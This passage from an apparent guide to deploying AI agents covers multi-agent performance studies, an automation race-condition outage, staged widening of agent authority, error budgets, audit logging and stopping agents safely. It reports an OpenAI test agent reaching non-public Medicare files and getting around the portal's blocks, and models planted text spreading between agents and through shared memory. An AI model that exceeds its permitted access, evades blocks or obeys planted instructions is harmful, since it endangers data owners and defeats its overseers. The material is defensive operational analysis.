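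A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times. The other versions averaged about 173 failures.

### Teams compared with single agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models and testing 260 combinations in all. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step simply joins their answers. A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out work and checks it, while a decentralised team debates until it agrees. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents message each other.

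| Arrangement | Average success | Model turns per task | Successes per token (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0.63 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.35 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 0.20 |

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research company filings, news and operations in parallel. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, with success rates between 17.0% and 34.6% compared with 56.8%. By analogy, a team might help a buyer compare ten suppliers but hinder a step-by-step repair.

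One proposed rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The statistical support for that threshold is weak. But an agent that fails more than half its tasks shouldn't have unattended write access anyway, so for unattended work the rule mostly favours a single agent.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In the multi-agent team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and about equally well in the other. On average, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower, and it typically used 2.8 to 6.1 times as many tokens. It didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes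 to the database.

The team's design partly explains this poor result. The planning agent never saw the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of its write orders exactly as issued. The team also often hit its token limit. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the comparisons where the rule predicted a benefit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

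An extra agent can still be worthwhile if it has a narrow job. In Bindschaedler's simulation, a reviewing agent prevented most of the harmful repairs that the typed interface still allowed. Separating the agent that reads outsiders' text from the one that writes can also improve security, even if the pair completes fewer tasks. An operator should measure whether the extra agent prevents harm, because it will certainly add cost. If a single agent costs 50 cents per task and a team costs four times as much, using the team for 1,000 tasks a day adds $1,500 to the daily bill.

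### Conflicting changes

Two agents can each follow their instructions and still cause a failure by changing the same thing. The October 2025 outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region shows how this happens, although it involved conventional automation rather than AI agents.

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates a service's name into network addresses. AWS had one program that wrote plans listing the right addresses and several copies of another, called the DNS Enactor, that applied them. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure happened in four steps:

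1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted old plans as part of a routine clean-up, including the one now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to do it manually. InfoQ (2025) quotes AWS's diagnosis of a "latent race condition", a hidden fault that appears only when processes act in a particular order. DynamoDB's errors lasted just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours. According to Particle News, AWS switched off both DNS programs worldwide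 until it could fix them.

Testing one Enactor alone would not have revealed the fault. Language-model agents may be more prone to such conflicts because they can spend minutes reasoning between reading a setting and changing it.

Operators can prevent many conflicts with a one-writer lock like the one in Stratus. Locks usually expire so that a crashed agent doesn't block the others forever. But a slow agent may write after its lock has expired, much as the delayed Enactor did. The system can prevent this by giving each setting a version number and, when an agent tries to write, refusing any change based on an old version.

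Version numbers let agents diagnose faults in parallel without holding a lock, but the agents have to repeat some work. If the system rejects five of 100 repairs a month and the agent needs three minutes each time to read the new settings and plan again, this adds 15 minutes of disruption a month.

Version numbers don't prevent duplicate purchases, because each order is a new record. Suppose a stock agent and a promotions agent both detect that a warehouse is 360 units short, and each orders 360. Both orders could fall within the cap. The operator can avoid this by making one agent the owner of each item, so the other has to send it a request. If ten orders a day each wait 15 minutes for the owner, and each minute of delay costs $2, ownership costs $300 a day. That is worthwhile if duplicate orders would cost more.

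Rate limits need to cover all agents together. If each of 50 agents may make two changes a minute, they can make 100 in total. If engineers need five minutes to notice a fault that all the agents share, the agents could make 500 bad changes in that time. A shared limit of four changes a minute would reduce that to 20, but an outage that needs 60 good changes would take 15 minutes to repair instead of less than one. An engineer could raise the limit after checking the first few changes.

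If the software that manages locks and limits stops working, the safe choice is usually to block all changes by agents and let engineers make urgent repairs with their emergency credentials.

### How errors and planted text spread

An agent often treats what another agent tells it as fact. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives an example in which one agent takes the wrong user number from a conversation and the next looks up accounts for the wrong person. In a hospital, an order agent could prescribe for the wrong patient because an intake agent chose the wrong record. To catch this, the order agent would need to compare the patient's name and date of birth with the original request, since the intake agent's summary may repeat the mistake.

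Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a person approving the first agent's plan may not see which tools the other agents will use. They compiled their list of 193 threats with help from generative AI and had an expert check it, so it shows what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams of agents working independently failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more.

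Planted text can spread further than an ordinary mistake if it tells each agent to copy the text into its messages to other agents. Suppose each agent writes to eight others, and each recipient has a 20% chance of obeying the text. One hijacked agent then hijacks 1.6 more on average, and the attack can grow. If each agent may write to only four others, the average falls to 0.8 and the attack dies out after reaching about five agents on average.

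An operator can therefore limit the spread by removing connections. Ten agents that can all message one another have 45 connections between them. If one coordinates and the others talk only to it, there are nine. The measurements suggest that this needn't make a team less capable, since centralised teams succeeded about as often as hybrid ones, which also allow messages between the other agents. The coordination failure rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

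When one agent coordinates the others, it becomes the most valuable target, so it shouldn't read outsiders' text directly. Shared memory also needs protection, because one agent can plant a note that all the others later read. Each agent could keep its own notes and have read-only access to a common set of facts that a person or a checking program has approved. Approving 30 new facts a day at two minutes each would take staff an hour, and agents would have to work without each fact until it was approved.

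Cutting a connection between agents can also block useful warnings. If a monitoring agent can't message a repair agent, the repair agent may restart a server during a backup. A message in a fixed format, such as "backup running on server 12 until 03:00", can carry the warning but not an instruction.

### One supplier for every agent

Agents that use the same model depend on the same supplier, so an outage or a model update affects them all at once. Suppliers also withdraw models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim, Gu and colleagues could not run it on two of their six sets of tasks.

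A change of model can be hard to notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field recording which model had replied. The harness should check that field on every call and stop unattended writes if the operator hasn't tested the model. The check takes almost no time, but an unannounced substitution would then halt the work until someone approves the new model or switches to another.

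A second supplier mainly protects against outages. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and 10% of those failures affect both, perhaps because the suppliers use the same cloud region. An operator with both suppliers then has neither available for about 4.6 hours a year, compared with 13 minutes if the failures were independent.

Keeping the second model ready requires testing, because prompts and limits that work for one model may not work for another. If testing each new version costs $5,000 and four versions come out a year, the second supplier costs $20,000 a year and prevents about 39 hours of lost service. That is worthwhile if an hour without agents costs more than about $500. The second supplier offers much less protection against wrong answers, because models from different companies share so many errors.

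A small model on the operator's own computers keeps working when an outside supplier fails. Such models can also do well at narrow tasks. In Yang and Shi's tests, Qwen 3.5 4B ran on a single laptop and completed 94.7% of telecoms tasks, compared with 91.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 77.3% for GPT-5 mini. But success at one job is weak evidence of success at another. When the same model had to plan for a team of agents, the harness couldn't read 56% of its plans.

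Capacity is another limit, because the laptop handled one request at a time. If an order takes three minutes, one laptop can process 20 an hour, so a company with 100 orders an hour needs five. The operator should also keep its own copy of the model, because the version of Qwen that Yang and Shi had planned to use became unavailable before they finished their tests.

Manual work is the only one of these options that doesn't need a language model, but it is much slower. Suppose agents normally place 1,000 orders a day and ten buyers can each spare four hours a day during an outage. At six minutes per order, they can place 400, so the company needs a list of which orders can wait. Buyers also need practice. Two hours a month for each of the ten comes to 240 hours a year, or $7,200 at $30 an hour.

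## Widening authority in stages, and stopping an agent that fails

An agent given full authority on its first day can do the most harm before its operator knows much about it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to widen an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and checks mature. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so operators should write down their own pass marks before the agent starts work. Otherwise, they may be tempted to lower a mark that the agent narrowly misses.

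### Four stages

| Stage | Evidence that permits the next stage | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: the agent works through past cases with its write tools disconnected | No serious mistake in, say, 1,000 cases, including rare and difficult ones | Nothing, but every new model or harness starts here |
| Suggestions: the agent proposes actions on live cases and staff decide | Staff who decide separately find few harmful proposals | A type of case that the replay didn't include |
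| Small share: the agent acts unattended on, say, 5% of cases, all low-risk and easy to undo | Outcomes at least as good as the staff's on similar cases | One serious mistake, or too many small ones |
| Wider: the operator raises the share and the value limits in steps | The same comparison, repeated at each step | The same mistakes, or a change in the work itself |

Suppose a warehouse places 100 purchase orders a day and tests an agent by replaying 1,000 past orders, or ten days' worth. The test software must show the agent only what buyers knew at the time, or the agent might read in the record that a shipment later arrived late. If the agent and the buyers chose differently in 200 cases, and a buyer needs five minutes to judge each difference, the review takes about 17 hours. If the review finds no serious mistakes, the rule of three puts the agent's rate of serious mistakes below about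 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A replay can't show how a supplier would have responded to a different order.

When the agent moves on to live suggestions, buyers should record their own decision before they see the agent's. Otherwise automation bias will make the two decisions match too often. This stage saves no labour, and comparing 1,000 pairs of decisions at two minutes each adds about 33 hours of work.

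The size of the small share is a compromise between safety and speed of learning. At five orders a day, the agent needs 60 days to place 300 orders, and a clean record would then put its error rate below about 1%. At 20 orders a day it needs only 15 days, but with a cap of $1,000 per order, the most it could lose in a day rises from $5,000 to $20,000. A clean record on routine orders is weak evidence of how the agent will handle unusual contracts, so it should go back to making suggestions for each new type of work.

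Each stage must also last long enough for mistakes to show, which may take months for a prescription renewal. Doctronic's pilot in Utah moves to the next phase after a set number of patients, so it could relax its checks before the results of earlier renewals are known.

Returning an agent to an earlier stage takes little work if the operator has kept the earlier stages ready. If each case takes ten minutes, 100 copies of a new agent can replay 1,000 cases in 100 minutes. A week in which the agent only suggests orders then takes more work, because buyers have to place 700 orders themselves. At six minutes each, that is 70 hours. Keeping the old version in service during that week avoids most of this work, unless the old version is the one that failed.

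### Error budgets

Engineers who run online services often use an error budget, an agreed amount of failure after which they stop making changes. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes of downtime. Once outages use up the budget, engineers release no new features and work only on reliability until the budget recovers.

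An operator can give an agent a similar budget in minutes of disruption, dollars or wrong orders. Suppose a purchasing agent makes an average of two mistakes a month, and a fault would triple that to six. If mistakes occur independently, two possible budgets compare as follows:

| Mistakes allowed per month | Chance of stopping a healthy agent in a given month | Chance of stopping the faulty agent within a month |
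|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 94% |
| 4 | 5% | 71% |

The smaller budget catches more faults but stops a healthy agent about one month in three. If the agent places 20 orders a day and stops for two weeks, buyers spend 28 hours placing its orders. That extra work may be acceptable when wrong orders are expensive, but not when buyers can cancel them for a few dollars.

Stopping an agent entirely can do more harm than its mistakes did. A repair agent might cause 50 minutes of disruption in a month but prevent 300 by acting faster than an engineer. An operator who froze all its repairs for exceeding a 43-minute disruption budget would make the service worse. The operator would do better to withdraw only the operation that caused the disruption and let the agent continue with harmless restarts.

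The error budget for some mistakes should be zero. A hospital is unlikely to agree in advance to any number of orders for the wrong patient, so a single one should return the agent to only making suggestions until someone has found the cause. The operator also has to keep checking the same share of the agent's work, because checking less would catch fewer mistakes and make the budget last longer.

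### How detection time limits speed

A rate limit shared by all agents reduces the damage from a common fault, but the operator still has to decide how strict to make it. If 30 agents each take two write actions a minute and someone stops them after ten minutes, they will have taken 600 actions, all of which could be wrong.

The operator can derive the limit from the damage that staff can repair. Let D be the number of wrong actions they can repair in an acceptable time, T the time from the first wrong action until the agents stop, and f the share of actions that the fault makes wrong. If the agents together take R actions per unit of time, they take R × f × T wrong actions before they stop. The limit is therefore

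R ≤ D / (f × T)

If three engineers can each reverse one change every two minutes, and the company can tolerate 40 minutes of repairs, D is 60. In the worst case every action is wrong, so f is 1. If T is ten minutes, the 30 agents together may take six actions a minute, a tenth of their full speed.

The operator can regain speed by detecting faults sooner or repairing them faster. Halving the detection time doubles the limit to 12 actions a minute. If the harness can automatically undo nine in ten wrong changes, the engineers need to reverse only one in ten, so D rises to 600 and the agents can run at full speed. This works only if the fault doesn't also disable the undo.

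Detection takes much longer in healthcare. Suppose the service that handles 2,000 renewals a day develops a fault that makes 5% of them wrong, and staff notice after 14 days, when it has issued 1,400 wrong renewals. If staff can reach only 200 patients in time, the service must be limited to 200 / (0.05 × 14), or about 286 renewals a day. Physicians would need 57 hours a day to handle the rest at two minutes each. If they instead spend just over three hours a day checking a random 100 renewals, and so detect the fault within two days, the limit rises to 2,000 a day, which is the service's full volume. Staff would still need good records to find the 200 affected patients among 4,000.

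### Reconstructing what an agent did

A list of tool calls shows what an agent did but often not why. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness make a record each time it moves information in one of eight ways:

- the agent reads something from outside
- the harness loads rules, tool descriptions or saved notes
- the harness shortens earlier text to save space
- the agent saves a note
- the harness merges old notes
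- the agent takes an action
- the harness rolls back an action
- the agent delegates work to another agent

When a harness shortens earlier text, it can remove an operator's instructions, and this step is easy to overlook. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which shortened versions kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. An investigator who saw only the tool calls might conclude that the agent had disobeyed a rule, when the harness had removed that rule from the agent's input.

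Each record contains the time, who was responsible, where the information came from and which approval covered the action. It also counts how often the agent has used that approval, because an agent that retries or restarts can act on the same approval several times. The record holds a pointer to the text rather than a copy, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It also includes the previous record's hash, which exposes later changes to the log. Zhang and colleagues would add the identity and search rank of every document the agent retrieved, so that an operator can spot documents that keep appearing in runs that break the rules.

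Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs and planted faults in half of them. A log of tool calls alone revealed 17% of the faulty runs. The full records revealed 98% of them, and just as often revealed which step caused the fault, with no false alarms. The planted faults closely matched the eight kinds of record, so the method will probably do worse on faults that nobody planned for. An agent could also act through a channel that the harness doesn't log.

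Text records take up little space. They average 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 of them needs about half a megabyte. A company with 1,000 such runs a day that keeps its records for 90 days would store 45 gigabytes, which costs about 90 cents a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. Storing the full text would add to this. Records from agents that work from screenshots need far more space, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per run. At one gigabyte per run, the same company would pay $1,800 a month.

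The privacy risk is harder to reduce. A healthcare agent's full text contains diagnoses and medication lists, and a second copy gives attackers another place to steal them. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping that text in an encrypted or restricted store and replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, which only someone with the key can match to the originals. Hashing doesn't work for images, so the harness has to crop screenshots or black out personal details. Deleting the text sooner also protects patients, but it may destroy the evidence before anyone discovers a harmful renewal.

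### The Medicare portal

Records do little to help stop an agent if nobody examines them in time. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines as part of a test reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

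| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved the non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
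| 24 September | The government announced the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It began that review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the records needed to find the breach in August.

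OpenAI said it waited to report the breach after discovering it because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

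OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force (*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, The Queenslander, 2026). In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to a parliamentary committee that the company's response had been inadequate.

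Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that this monitoring enabled the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is much sooner than 83 days, but the monitoring did not prevent the agent from gaining access.

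On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. He promised a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and standards that would require AI companies to report incidents quickly (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). The review only recommends that officials consider reporting requirements, and it sets no start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

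Other operators can copy the real-time alarm without much extra work. Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. A harness could pause any agent that keeps trying to reach a system after being refused access. If this happens in 20 of 1,000 runs a day and a person spends three minutes checking each one, the checks take an hour a day.

### Stopping without leaving work half done

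Withdrawing an agent's credentials is the quickest way to stop it, but can leave the system in a worse state than letting it finish would. Suppose a repair agent has moved traffic away from three of ten servers so that it can restart them. If it loses access then, each of the other seven has to keep handling 43% more traffic than usual, and some of them may fail.

An ordinary stop should block new tasks, finish or undo the current operation, withdraw the agent's credentials and give staff a list of unfinished work. This may take several minutes. If an attacker may control the agent, the operator needs an emergency stop that withdraws access immediately, because finishing the operation could complete the attack. Staff then have to repair whatever the agent left half done.

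The operator also has to decide in advance what state to leave the system in when the agent is stopped. In a data centre, the usual safe state is a freeze on changes. Services keep running on their current settings, automatic restarts and interlocks stay on, and engineers make urgent repairs with their emergency credentials. A freeze is safe only for a limited time. If a disk is 80% full and another 5% of its capacity fills each day, engineers have four days before it is full.

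When an agent running a supply chain is stopped, the safe state is the last plan that a person approved. Freezing everything could leave the warehouse out of stock if the agent has cancelled one supplier's order but not yet placed the replacement. Instead, a buyer places the missing order and the purchasing software keeps sending the regular ones. The approved plan gradually goes out of date. If it assumes sales of 120 units a day and customers buy 132, a reserve of 120 units covers the difference for ten days.

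A hospital needs written downtime procedures, with paper order forms, recent printouts of patients' medications and the phone numbers of on-call staff. A nurse or pharmacist has to get the list of the agent's unfinished work at once, because the agent may have cancelled a patient's old dose without ordering the new one. The procedures should also rank patients by urgency. If 100 of the 2,000 patients who request a renewal each day have run out of tablets, a physician can handle those 100 in about three hours and 20 minutes, while most of the others can wait a day.

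People may be too slow to trigger a stop. If an agent takes 60 wrong actions a minute, a program that stops it in ten seconds would let through ten of them, compared with 600 for a person who needs ten minutes. MeriTalk reports that Nitin Pillai of the security firm Appgate, which is developing such a program, considers the inability to disable agents quickly a common gap. But a program responding to a false alarm could shut down a critical system, and the unusual activity that sets off alarms is most common during an outage, when the agents may be most useful.

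One compromise is to let software block an agent's new write actions but leave any wider shutdown to a person. This fits the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), which recommends that automated responses to security incidents be "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". If the software blocks the agent by mistake twice a month and an engineer lifts each block in 30 minutes, the agent loses an hour of work a month.

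Restarting an agent can bring back the cause of its failure. To save time, the server that runs a model may keep partial results from text it has already processed. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, results left over from a cancelled step changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the harness had removed that step's text. Rebuilding the stored results solved the problem every time. An operator should therefore restart the agent in a clean session and limit it to making suggestions until someone knows why it failed.

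### Whether staff can still do the work

The time gained by a safe state is useful only if staff can still do the agent's work. Most of the direct evidence on whether they keep their skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. Budzyń and colleagues concluded that continuous exposure to AI might make doctors worse at finding growths without it, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

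The study wasn't randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations for the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the heavier workload may have been the cause.

A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period and 27.2% after it, though given the margin of error, their true rate could still have fallen to about 23%. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5%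 with AI, but it is unclear whether the gain lasted.

These results neither prove nor rule out a loss of skill. They are also a weak guide to agents that take over a whole job, because the doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, whereas a buyer whose agent places every order may go a year without practising.

An operator can test the fallback by triggering the agent's ordinary stop during a quiet period and having staff follow the written procedures. Observers record how long the agent takes to stop, whether the system reaches its safe state, and how many cases staff complete correctly. Engineers should test the emergency stop on a copy of the system, where half-finished operations do no harm. In a hospital, the agent can keep working in the background, with its results hidden from the staff taking part, so that a supervisor can step in if an urgent request waits too long.

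In the earlier example, ten buyers could place 400 orders a day during an outage. If a drill shows that each order now takes them nine minutes instead of six, they can place only about 267. The company then has to give them more practice, find more buyers or let more orders wait.

Regular work can also provide practice. If the harness sends buyers a random 5% of 1,000 daily orders, they spend five hours a day on them, or about 150 hours a month, compared with only 20 hours for the monthly practice sessions in the earlier example. The extra work also lets the operator compare the buyers' current error rate with the agent's when deciding whether to widen the agent's authority.
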